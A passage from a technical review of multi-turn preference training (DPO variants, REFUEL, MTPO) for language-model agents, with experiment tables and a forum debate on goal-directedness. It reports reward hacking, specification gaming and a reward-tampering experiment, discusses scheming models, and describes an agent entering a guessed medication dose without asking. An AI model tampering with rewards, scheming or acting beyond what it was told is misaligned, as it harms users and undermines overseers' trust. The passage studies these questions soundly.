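Truong and colleagues go further and compare individual steps. Their program matches each step of a successful trajectory with the most similar step of an unsuccessful one, and the DPO loss treats the successful trajectory's action as the winner in every match. This gives many comparisons per pair of trajectories, but the labels still come from the final result, so a sensible step in a trajectory that failed for some other reason counts as a loser.

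### Learning from whole conversations

Lang and colleagues still compare whole conversations but replace DPO with reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), does not use the Bradley-Terry model. It searches for a policy that produces conversations judges prefer, on average, to those of any other policy, allowing for a KL penalty. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategies.

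The algorithm defines a Q-function without a reward. For a message in a given state, it is the probability that the finished conversation will beat a complete conversation by an opposing policy, minus the KL penalties still to come. The opponent starts from the original prompt, not from the current state, so the Q-value is low if an earlier mistake has already spoiled the conversation. The opponent is the current policy itself, and each round updates the probability of every message:

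$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q(s,a)}$$

Here η is the step size. The update makes messages with high Q-values more likely, while the first factor pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium if the Q-values are exact and every state has its own adjustable probabilities.

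With a language model, the Q-values have to be estimates. The program samples two conversations per prompt from the current policy. A preference model trained beforehand on recorded comparisons predicts which one judges would prefer. At each turn, a critic network estimates the probability that the conversation will be the preferred one, so a message gets credit when it raises that probability. Unlike offline DPO, this method keeps generating new conversations, so the histories come from the policy itself.

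Lang and colleagues also describe a version that uses a Bradley-Terry reward model, which they call multi-turn RLHF. The update is the same, but the Q-function contains the expected reward instead of the probability of winning. The two versions learn different behaviour in the ask-or-answer example. Multi-turn RLHF learns to ask, because asking has the higher mean reward. MTPO learns to answer, because answering wins 58% of comparisons with asking. This is consistent with MTPO's objective, which is to win as often as possible, regardless of the size of each win. Whether that objective is right depends on whether a rare, very good outcome should outweigh many slightly disappointing ones.

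### Regression on future reward

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, stays closer to DPO. It uses log-ratios and pairs, and it needs no critic. In each round, the program picks a turn at random and lets the current policy π<sub>k</sub> conduct the conversation up to that turn. From the resulting state s, the policy writes two different messages, a and a′, and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores the complete conversations, and the policy trains on the squared error

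$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s)}{\pi_k(a'\mid s)}\right]-\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

The term in the first bracket comes from the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the Q-function as the reward and the current policy as the reference. Both messages follow the same history, so the partition function for that state cancels. The Q-values are unknown, but the score of one finished conversation is an unbiased estimate of the Q-value of the message that began it.

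Squared error averages out luck, because the prediction that minimises it is the mean of the target. In the ask-or-answer example, the difference in score is 9.4 in one pair out of ten and −0.6 in the rest. The mean is 0.4, which is the true difference in Q-values. With η = 1, the policy asks 60% of the time after the first round. Each later round starts from the previous round's policy, so the log-ratios add up, and after ten rounds the policy asks 98% of the time. REFUEL penalises departure only from the previous policy, so no penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

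Single conversations are still noisy. The target in the example has a standard deviation of 3, so it takes about 225 pairs for the estimated mean of 0.4 to be two standard errors above zero. More data does help here, whereas DPO on single comparisons converges to the wrong answer however many pairs it has.

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL eventually does about as well as any policy whose conversations the training covers, provided that the regression predicts well on average. The histories come from the policy's own conversations, which removes the covariate shift. Using these conversations also updates the Q-values, so asking a question that seemed useless while the model ignored the answers can gain value once the model has learned to use them. The method requires returning to the same point in a conversation and continuing it twice. This is easy with a simulated user, for which Gao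 and colleagues use another language model. A real customer can't repeat a conversation from the middle, so what the model learns about the effects of its messages is only as accurate as the simulation.

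## What goal-directed means, and the arguments about DPO

A model trained with REFUEL learns to ask a question because conversations that contained the question ended better. Whether this makes the model goal-directed depends on the definition, and people who disagree about DPO often use the term differently. Some mean that the model gets good results on long tasks. Others mean that it chooses early actions for their later effects and changes them when conditions change. Still others mean that the network contains a representation of a goal that drives its choices.

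### Results, steering and internal goals

Good results are the easiest to test for, by running the task many times and recording how often the system succeeds. But a robot that has memorised the route through a maze passes this test every time, as long as the maze stays the same.

Moving a wall shows that the robot isn't steering, because it still turns left where the opening used to be. We can test a network in the same way by changing what an action leads to, keeping the weights frozen, and checking whether the network's actions change. With the support assistant, the simulated customer could mention early on that this router permanently loses its settings after a reset. An assistant that chooses messages for their effects should then stop recommending resets, while one that has only learned to answer connection problems with reset instructions will keep recommending them.

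An answer under *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the LessWrong forum, describes a smaller case. A network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the network has no input, training with REINFORCE teaches it to choose left every time. When the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training changes its behaviour. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can adapt without further training if its input includes the history of its own rewards. Trained in the same way, it also scores perfectly while the left lever is rewarded, but after a switch it makes the wrong choice perhaps five times and then changes levers, even though its weights are frozen.

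Adapting doesn't prove that a network contains a goal. According to the same answer, a one-line rule could replace the recurrent network. The rule repeats the last choice if the rewards add up to more than a threshold, and otherwise switches. With a suitable threshold it passes the same test, although it doesn't predict what reward a lever will give.

To test for an internal goal, researchers have to intervene in the network. They would look for a pattern of activity that represents the goal, replace it with the pattern for another goal, and check whether the network's choices change to match the new goal, including in situations they did not use to find the pattern. Having an internal goal does not guarantee achieving it, just as a beginner at chess tries to win but usually loses.

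A participant in the same forum discussion with a background in cognitive neuroscience adds a test from that field. Neuroscientists call an animal's behaviour goal-directed if it follows the animal's current need, such as hunger or thirst, and habitual if it does not. The participant says a system with no explicit model of the world can pass this test if its input includes the current goal and it generalises well enough. This fits language models, since the prompt usually states what the user wants.

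A model that takes its goal from the prompt has different goals in different conversations. Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, on the same forum, that this is unstable. In his example, a person who ignores free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. A commenter there doubts that high capability requires one fixed goal. Gillen's example depends on a system that can notice and correct its own inconsistencies. Offline DPO has no step in which the model does this, though something like it could happen within a long interaction.

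### Two measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which scores how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour, can test for steering if the situations vary enough. For a single choice among n actions it is

$$\max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_k(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_k(a\mid s)\propto e^{k\,u(s,a)}$$

Here u(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s. The policy π<sub>k</sub> belongs to an imaginary agent that favours actions with higher expected utility, more strongly as k increases. The measure uses the k that best predicts the real system's choices. The score is how much better π<sub>k</sub> predicts those choices than giving every action equal probability would. π<sub>k</sub> has the same form as the best policy in DPO's derivation, with a uniform reference policy and k in place of 1/β.

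Suppose that half of all customers have a loose cable and half have corrupted settings, that the router's lights show which, and that each fault has its own fix. Utility is 1 if the connection works afterwards and 0 if not. Three assistants then score as follows:

| Assistant | Both faults occur | Only settings faults occur |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the right fix | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sends the right fix nine times in ten | 0.37 | 0.37 |
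| Always sends reset instructions | 0 | 0.69 |

The assistant that always sends reset instructions gets the maximum score if every test customer needs a reset. A high score on a narrow set of tests is therefore weak evidence of steering.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities. The researchers test those abilities separately on subtasks, use the results to predict how well the model should do on the whole task, and compare the prediction with its actual performance. For instance, an assistant that reads the lights correctly 90% of the time and picks the right fix for a known fault 80% of the time should restore about 72% of connections. If it restores only 36%, it is using about half of its ability. Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities, and prompts that encouraged them had only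 a moderate effect.

A weak model can score highly on this measure while failing most tasks, so the measure separates goal-directedness from good results. Neither measure uses the network's internals, so neither can detect an internal goal.

### The same optimum, so the same incentives

The derivation gives DPO and RLHF the same best policy, which suggests that they should also encourage the same behaviour. Adam Gleave tentatively made this argument in the discussion under *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay on AI systems that exploit weaknesses in the models used to train or check them. Another commenter had suggested that DPO avoids the problem because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave, who had not yet read the DPO paper closely, replied that if the derivation worked as claimed, he would "expect the resulting policy incentives to be similar".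 His hunch was that reward hacking (getting a high reward in ways the developers did not intend) was still present but had become implicit.

The mathematical premise, that DPO optimises the RLHF objective, is sound under the conditions of the derivation. *RLHF without RL* (ICLR Blogposts) states it without qualification, saying that DPO does this "purely by supervised learning". But a claim about incentives also requires training to bring the model close enough to the best policy to share that policy's properties.

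Both steps can fail. Training on a limited dataset leaves some responses unconstrained, and a real network may not be able to represent the best policy. Even the optimum differs when a customer's replies are unpredictable, as in the ask-or-answer example.

Gleave's hunch about reward hacking depends on only a rough similarity, and it has held up well. He proposed testing it with a study of over-optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues later ran. They found over-optimisation in DPO models, though only for single responses. Gleave also remarked that reinforcement learning becomes a more natural choice once a model uses tools or talks with people.

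Even if the argument is right, it shows only that DPO is as goal-directed as RLHF on the same judgements, which may not be very goal-directed. If judges compare single replies without considering what follows, the RLHF optimum is short-sighted too. The argument also covers only results and steering, not internal goals, because two networks can give every response the same probability and compute those probabilities differently.

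It would count against the argument if DPO and RLHF models, trained on the same comparisons of whole conversations with predictable replies, reacted differently when an opening message stopped working.

### Supervised learning with one bit per choice

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a post by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), takes the opposite view because of how DPO trains. The commenter objects to using today's preference training as a guide to reinforcement learning in general. In reinforcement learning as researchers long understood it, a network acts in the world and receives rewards that depend on what happens, whereas in DPO people rate outputs. The commenter therefore describes DPO as a "low-bandwidth NN-assisted supervised learning algorithm", where NN stands for neural network. Picking one of two responses provides about one bit of information, while writing a training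 example provides many.

The commenter doesn't conclude that DPO creates less goal pursuit. That conclusion also requires the premise that goal pursuit comes mainly from acting and being rewarded for the consequences.

One choice for each of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 prompts limits the bandwidth to at most 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. This would be very little for teaching a model to plan from nothing, but it could be plenty for selecting a way of behaving that the model has already learned. Another reader of the post uses "light RLHF" to mean training that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new, and says that a single round of DPO on fewer than 100,000 examples certainly qualifies. The reader adds that a small amount of reinforcement learning could in principle change a model a great deal, but does not think this happens in practice.

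In a post, TurnTrout calls it implausible that scaling up networks and adding light RLHF would produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so it can pursue hidden aims later. The post excludes training designed to make a model agentic. The reader who defined light RLHF agrees that a schemer is unlikely but puts the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%.

Training on a fixed dataset removes a model's incentive to influence the data it learns from. Under the essay on vulnerable systems, a commenter asks whether an agent trained to imitate people might install surveillance to make them easier to predict. The reply is that training on a fixed dataset would not reward this, because the demonstrations were recorded before the agent did anything. The same reasoning applies to offline DPO, where nothing the model writes can alter the labels. It applies less to online DPO, where a model can learn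 what the judge rates highly. The essay rates the incentive to exploit a helper model as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low for imitation, though it calls these ratings subjective.

The argument relies too heavily on the word "supervised", which describes how training computes the update. The labels can still carry information about distant consequences. When judges compare finished responses, the policy that best fits their choices selects early tokens for what they lead to, as the token-level derivation showed. Gopalan also calls DPO a single supervised learning objective, but that description doesn't limit what the judges can consider.

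Another commenter replied that the real contrast is between online and offline learning. They attributed most reward hacking to unstable online training, as in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. They called offline reinforcement learning "surprisingly stable". The distinction is useful, but the over-optimisation results show that offline DPO is not reliably stable.

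Gillen goes further and retracts a view much like the original argument. Gillen used to tell people that reinforcement learning is what makes language models potentially dangerous, and that a little fine-tuning would leave them safe. Gillen now argues that a system able to do research must cope with obstacles it has never met, so it needs some model of why actions lead to outcomes and must choose actions for the outcomes they lead to. On this argument, any sufficiently capable system will have some goal-directedness, whichever method produced it.

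This claim is about systems that are already highly capable. If DPO cannot produce the ability to overcome new obstacles, Gillen's reasoning does not imply that DPO produces goals. If an earlier stage of training produced that ability, DPO may still influence what the model uses it for.

The supervised-learning argument is mainly about steering and internal goals, since nobody denies that imitation can produce good results on familiar tasks. The argument would be seriously weakened if a model with little foresight gained as much from offline DPO as from online reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and if the two trained models adapted equally well when the consequences of actions changed.

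### A matter of degree

A commenter replying to a post by the writer gwern takes a position between these two. The commenter thinks a model trained by maximum likelihood on offline data is "still somewhat goal directed", but less so than one trained by repeatedly reinforcing its own samples. Much of the text people write records someone pursuing an aim, so predicting it well requires simulating a goal-directed agent. But likelihood training also has to cover every other way the text could continue. Reinforcing the model's own samples over many rounds improves their quality but reduces that variety.

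The support assistant shows how this could work. Suppose the recorded assistants ask about the router's lights in a third of conversations and send reset instructions in the rest. As before, asking restores the connection 70% of the time and sending instructions 40% of the time. A model trained to imitate these records asks a third of the time. If a developer then keeps only the model's successful conversations, trains it to imitate those, and repeats the process, the model asks 47% of the time after one round, 73% after three and 99% after ten. Every round is ordinary imitation, but asking becomes more common because it succeeds more often and so makes up a larger share of the conversations the developer keeps.

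Offline DPO falls in the middle. It pushes the model away from rejected responses, so the model does not have to reproduce every recorded response, but it never tests the model's new behaviour. Iterated DPO does, because each round gives judges fresh samples of what the model now does. The practical benefit of repetition comes from these samples, and the number of rounds matters less. If the rewards stay fixed, each round reaches its exact optimum and each result becomes the next reference policy, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

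Another commenter in the discussion with Gillen says the difference between training on next-token prediction and training for long-term results is "purely a matter of degree of myopia". A model trained only on short steps is less likely to become good at long chains of thought, because its developers are relying on what it learns from the short steps to generalise to long chains. This suggests that in preference training, the length of the text that judges compare could matter as much as whether the data are fresh.

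A model can become less varied without getting better at steering a conversation. For example, an assistant that asks about the lights in every conversation, even after the customer has described them, has lost variety but gained no foresight. A defender of the position can reply that selection would remove this habit too, if the training conversations included enough customers who had already described the lights. That is a fair reply, but it means the effect depends on how varied the training situations are, as well as on how often the model trains on its own samples.

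Researchers could test this position's prediction about results and steering by training two copies of the same model with DPO, one on fixed pairs and the other on pairs renewed from its own conversations, using the same number of judgements for each. If the second copy were no better at adapting than the first, the claim about reinforcing a model's own samples would be wrong, at least for DPO.

### Judging the trained system

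According to the answer with the two levers, no particular algorithm is necessary or sufficient to produce an agent, and what counts "is the outcome". REINFORCE produced both the network that always chose left and the one that adapted. Evolution produced people, who plan, although evolution itself does not. So even if an algorithm does not itself optimise reward, the systems it produces might.

According to the answer, the same reasoning applies to models trained only to predict text. On this reasoning, agency should appear when the text comes from agents and is rich enough, and when the network and computing budget are large enough. It would not appear if the text came from a random generator or if the network were too small.

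This is a convincing warning against arguing from labels, and it corrects both of the first two arguments. It is less useful to a developer who has to choose a method before training. Offline training could still change the odds of goal-directedness, just as smoking changes the odds of lung cancer even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease.

The lever example also depended on two conditions. The network received its reward history as input, and its training included changes that made adapting worthwhile. A language model always has the conversation so far as input, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the dataset. If reset instructions win every comparison in which they appear, the pairs don't show the model when a reset is a bad idea.

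"Outcome" here means behaviour, so the argument is about results and steering. It would be much weaker if the type of algorithm still predicted how well models adapt after researchers matched the starting model, data and amount of training.

### Whether trained models pursue reward

These arguments reflect a dispute about whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue reward for its own sake. TurnTrout argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally does not. The essay calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably gave up the pizza to get the reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation in the network led to it, and that computation may be aimed at the pizza rather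 than at reward. A later note limits the essay to algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE.

The lever example shows that a simple algorithm can produce a system that tracks reward when reward is one of its inputs. It was meant as a counterexample, since the recurrent network follows the payoff when it moves from one lever to another. But the payoff is the whole task in that example, so the network's choices can't show whether it is pursuing the payoff or the task.

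Many people have since taken reward hacking by language models as evidence against the essay. In a later defence, TurnTrout replies that most of it is specification gaming, which means satisfying the task in an unintended way, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, the fully trained model did so in only 45 of 32,768 trials. TurnTrout, who gives the lower figure of 8, counts this as support. However, the experiment tested only tampering, and a low rate in one early model is weak evidence about current agents. TurnTrout also concedes that nobody knows how to reliably test why a model took an action. A model that writes "to get higher reward" while reasoning may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, serving some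 other goal, or valuing reward itself.

TurnTrout now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it. The prediction in the defence is still that standard training will not produce reward optimisation spontaneously. A published result would refute this if a model that had not been instructed or trained to do so chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal.

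A critical review of the other TurnTrout post is less reassuring. The reviewer concedes that deep learning may not converge on the policy with the highest reward, but notes that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to find that policy. The reviewer argues that if a system would be unsafe when training works perfectly, errors in training are unlikely to make it safe, and compares relying on them to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations leave out some errors. The argument concerns systems that keep learning and maximise long-term consequences. An offline DPO model stops learning when training ends, and it takes later consequences into account only as far as its comparisons and earlier training have taught it to.

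DPO also changes what "pursuing reward" could mean. The model receives no reward signal during training, so there is no signal for it to tamper with. The implicit reward is not evidence that the model pursues reward, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. One commenter on the same post says that methods like DPO maximise reward only in the sense that text predictors minimise prediction error. The model learns habits that happen to score well and does not reason about the score.

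A program built around the model can still search for high-reward responses. Another answer to the forum question gives the example of sampling many responses and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. A developer could do this with DPO's implicit reward, and the whole program would then optimise that reward even if the network does not.

A DPO model could also learn to pursue the judges' approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives aimed at whatever training selects for. It suggests training might favour such a motive because a single goal that applies in every context gets reinforced more often. One could test the support assistant for this motive by constructing cases where the reply judges would choose differs from the one that repairs the connection, and telling the assistant which reply is which.

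## What experiments on multi-turn tasks show

Most experiments with DPO on multi-turn tasks measure results, such as the reward an agent collects or the share of questions it answers correctly. They show that DPO can improve behaviour over ten or more turns. They provide less evidence about steering, because researchers rarely change the situation partway through and check whether the model adapts. None of the experiments below tests for an internal goal in the network.

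### Expert trajectories against failed ones

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three simulated tasks. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments through text commands, and in ALFWorld it uses text commands to do household chores. The expert trajectories average about 5 turns in WebShop, 14 in ScienceWorld and 10 in ALFWorld.

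In exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), the researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate the experts. The fine-tuned model then attempted every training task once. When its reward differed from the expert's, the researchers paired the two trajectories and labelled the higher-scoring one the winner. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then had it attempt the same tasks again to collect new failures for another round. They ran two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. "New" tasks are variations missing from the training data, such as boiling lead when the training task was boiling water.

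| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.179 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitating experts | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.530 | 0.600 | 0.672 |
| Same model, best of ten attempts | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.576 | 0.621 | 0.694 |
| Imitating experts and own successes | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 | 0.629 | 0.664 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 | 0.221 | 0.291 |
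| ETO | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.724 |

With one attempt per task, ETO scored higher than the best of ten attempts by the fine-tuned model. This suggests that ETO did more than make the model's occasional successes more frequent. Its largest gain over imitation was on the new ScienceWorld variations, where a memorised route would help least. The goal in these tasks is stated at the start and stays the same, so they test whether the model can pursue a new goal but not whether it can adjust when the goal changes.

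The comparison with PPO is much less informative. PPO left the model worse than its starting point on four of the five test sets. Song and colleagues attribute this to instability, especially with ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward. A PPO run that worked might have done better than ETO.

Repeating the training with new failures improved performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld for two rounds, but performance then declined. On ALFWorld, performance rose in the first round but was below that of the fine-tuned starting model after the second and third. Every round used the same training tasks and expert trajectories, so later rounds contrasted new failures with the same successes, and Song and colleagues think the model overfitted to them.

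The expert trajectories also make it harder to tell what DPO taught the model. If an expert wrote nearly every winning trajectory and the model wrote nearly every losing one, training can lower the loss by making the model write more like the expert, without identifying the action that caused a failure. A test on WebShop without expert data supports this concern. In that test, DPO helped only after the model had learned to do the task by imitation. DPO on pairs of the untuned model's own trajectories lowered its score from 0.179 to 0.125. Imitating its own best trajectories raised the score to 0.484, and DPO after that raised it to 0.512.

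### DMPO against plain DPO

Shi and colleagues used the same tasks to test DMPO, the loss that gives earlier messages more weight. Expert trajectories were again the winners. The losers came from the fine-tuned model's attempts at the training tasks, and the researchers did not renew them. In the first experiment below, they removed losing trajectories with repeated actions or meaningless text. All the models are versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat:

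| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

The DMPO paper copies its PPO scores from the ETO paper, where PPO started from a different fine-tuned model. That model scored 0.674 on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks before PPO lowered its score, although PPO appears to improve on fine-tuning in the DMPO paper's table. ETO's WebShop score is 0.674 in the ETO paper but 0.698 in the DMPO paper. That difference is eight times DMPO's lead over ETO on WebShop, so the lead is weak evidence that DMPO is better there. DMPO's lead on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks is more substantial.

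The second experiment compared DMPO with plain DPO, this time using the noisy trajectories as losers. It tested two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on five test sets each. DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, by between 0.005 and 0.025. Some of these gaps are no larger than the variation between random seeds. DPO scored higher on familiar ALFWorld tasks with both models, and its lead of 0.041 with Llama was the largest difference in the experiment.

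The choice of losing trajectories mattered more than the choice of loss. DMPO scored 0.619 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks when trained with noisy losing trajectories and 0.724 after filtering. A small discount factor γ, which concentrates the loss on the first messages, worked best with noisy losing trajectories, and a larger γ worked best with clean ones.

Trajectory length had a clearer effect. Shi and colleagues divided the noisy ScienceWorld losers into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. As the losers got longer, the performance of plain DPO fell quickly while DMPO's held up. They credit DMPO's correction for length. But longer noisy trajectories probably also contain more meaningless messages near the end, and DMPO gives those messages less weight than DPO does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because length and the number of late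 meaningless messages probably increase together.

### Comparing single steps as well as trajectories

ETO and DMPO compare whole trajectories, so the comparisons don't show which steps mattered. Song and colleagues also tried comparing single steps on WebShop. They followed the expert's trajectory up to some point, let the model choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With ETO's usual settings, training on these pairs reduced the model's score from 0.631 to 0.083. A lower learning rate and a larger β prevented this drop, but the resulting score of 0.628 was no improvement. Mixing step pairs with trajectory pairs gave 0.643, less than trajectory pairs alone.

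Truong and colleagues got the opposite result in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to plan the steps of a system that answers questions with tools such as web search and Python. For each question, the current model produced four trajectories. A score based mainly on whether the final answer was correct, with small deductions for extra tool calls and steps, selected the best and worst as a pair. The pairs were therefore always fresh, and no expert wrote any of them. The first two columns below are search-based question answering, GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants, and AIME is a mathematics competition:

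| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Flow-GRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| DPO on trajectories and matched steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, with more weight on hard pairs | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

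Trajectory-level DPO did much worse than Flow-GRPO even with fresh data. Adding comparisons between matched steps put it ahead on three of the four benchmarks, and giving more weight to pairs that the model still ordered incorrectly put it ahead on all four. Poor credit assignment could therefore explain much of the original gap.

The two step-level experiments differ in too many ways to show when comparing individual steps helps. Song and colleagues judged a single action after a perfect history, whereas Truong and colleagues matched similar steps in two complete attempts by the same model. Their 2026 experiment also used a different model, a much smaller β and new pairs throughout training.

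Truong and colleagues prove that DPO and a simplified form of GRPO push the model in the same direction for any pair of a successful and an unsuccessful trajectory. They conclude that DPO is a more efficient way to get the same result. In their own experiments, however, trajectory-level DPO scored 8 to 16 points lower than Flow-GRPO, so the proof does not guarantee similar performance. One difference is that GRPO learns from every trajectory in a group, while this version of DPO uses only the best and the worst.

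### Asking for missing information

The support assistant in earlier sections had to choose between asking a question and acting immediately. Jung and colleagues trained models on a similar choice. Their assistant has a list of software tools. It should call a tool if the request contains all the necessary details, ask for any that are missing, and decline if no tool fits.

They built 16,794 pairs automatically and kept them fixed. A language model rewrote complete requests as incomplete ones and added the follow-up questions. The program then paired each request with a conversation suited to it and one suited to a different kind of request. Asking a question therefore wins when details are missing and loses when they are not. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after further pretraining and fine-tuning on tool use:

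| Training | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits | Makes the correct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 63.9% | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| More fine-tuning, on the preferred conversations | 80.6% | 91.3% | 45.7% |
| Plain DPO on whole conversations | 80.6% | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| DiaTool-DPO | 91.7% | 91.3% | 85.7% |

Training the model to imitate the preferred conversations made it ask questions more often, but also made its tool calls much worse. With DPO, the model asked just as often and its tool calls did not suffer this way, probably because the rejected conversations show it when a question is unnecessary. This is a limited form of steering, since whether the model asks depends on what the request contains.

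DiaTool-DPO's further gain came from correcting for conversation length and requiring a margin between the preferred and rejected conversations. The published percentages fit a test set of only 36 requests with missing details, so its 11-point lead over plain DPO amounts to four requests. Each model was also trained only once. The gains varied between models. On a proprietary model with 8 billion parameters, DiaTool-DPO raised the score for asking for missing details from 69.4% to 83.3% but lowered correct refusals from 91.3% to 82.6%. The Llama model made the correct call only 2.9% of the time when it was not fine-tuned first, which again suggests that DPO needs a model that can already do the task.

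The benchmark supplies a recorded history before each turn and scores that turn alone. A model therefore gets credit for asking a sensible question whether or not it would use the answer well. Early mistakes also can't affect later turns, which Jung and colleagues suggest is why DMPO's extra weight on early turns made almost no difference in their tests. The experiment shows that fixed pairs can teach a model when to ask, but not that the conversations end better.

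### Acting safely with tools

A request can also be dangerous because the agent does not know enough to carry it out. In one task from ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but does not give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B looked up the current prescription, guessed a new dose of 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it. After DPO training for safety, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose.

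In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) collected 3,888 trajectories by running 27 language models on all 144 ToolEmu tasks. Two of these models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut built fixed DPO datasets from pairs of trajectories whose scores differed by at least two points, and used them to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Plaut kept half of the tasks for testing and had each trained model scored by the judge that had not supplied its training labels.

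Before safety training, the open-weight models all tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The training changed this substantially on the test tasks. DPO on fixed trajectories written mostly by other models can therefore teach models to ask before acting, even on new tasks.

Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness. To measure how much of the first stage survived, Plaut compared their safety with that of models trained only for helpfulness:

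$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S\text{ then }H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

S stands for safety training and H for helpfulness training. A persistence of 0 means the second stage erased all the benefit of the first, and 1 means it erased none. When safety training came first, its average persistence was 0.84 with both values of β. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of its gain survived safety training (0.11 and 0.04). The KL penalty cannot easily explain this difference, because it kept each stage near the previous model in both orders. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled this out.

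None of the models learned to be both safe and helpful. Across all training configurations, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on the average of the two scores produced a model that fell on the same line. Yet the data contained better strategies, including trajectories from GPT-5.1 that scored well on both measures. An agent could get full marks by using its tools to check which actions were safe and then taking them.

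That strategy takes more foresight than asking or acting, because the agent has to choose its first step for the information that step will provide. DPO instead changed how inclined the models were to act. This is weak evidence against the idea that such training readily teaches multi-step plans. The combined dataset was much smaller than the others, which may have prevented the models from learning the better strategy. The test also ends when the agent asks the user a question, so we can't tell from it what the agent would do with the answer.

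### The implicit reward inside online training

The implicit reward can also help with credit assignment when another algorithm trains the policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, tested this on conversations with a simulated user. In the tutoring task, the user knows a complete mathematics problem but reveals it in parts, so the model has to ask for the rest. In the other two tasks, the model writes a document to the user's wishes or gives a diagnosis with medical advice.

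ITPO trains a second network alongside the policy so that the network's log-ratios, summed over a whole conversation, predict the final outcome. Each turn's implicit reward is the part of that sum that comes from its own tokens. This reward has the same form as DPO's, but the network learns from the outcomes of single conversations instead of pairs and keeps updating as the policy produces new conversations. A normalised version divides the actual outcome among the turns in proportion to e<sup>R/η</sup>, where R is a turn's implicit reward and η controls how unequal the shares are. If three turns have implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and η is 1, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the outcome. If the outcome is 0, every turn receives 0, so this version can't identify which turn caused the failure.

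The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The results below use RLOO, an online algorithm that compares each conversation with others from the same starting prompt:

| Reward given to each turn | Tutoring, accuracy | Writing, similarity to target | Medical, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Final outcome, the same for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Outcome divided by a language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
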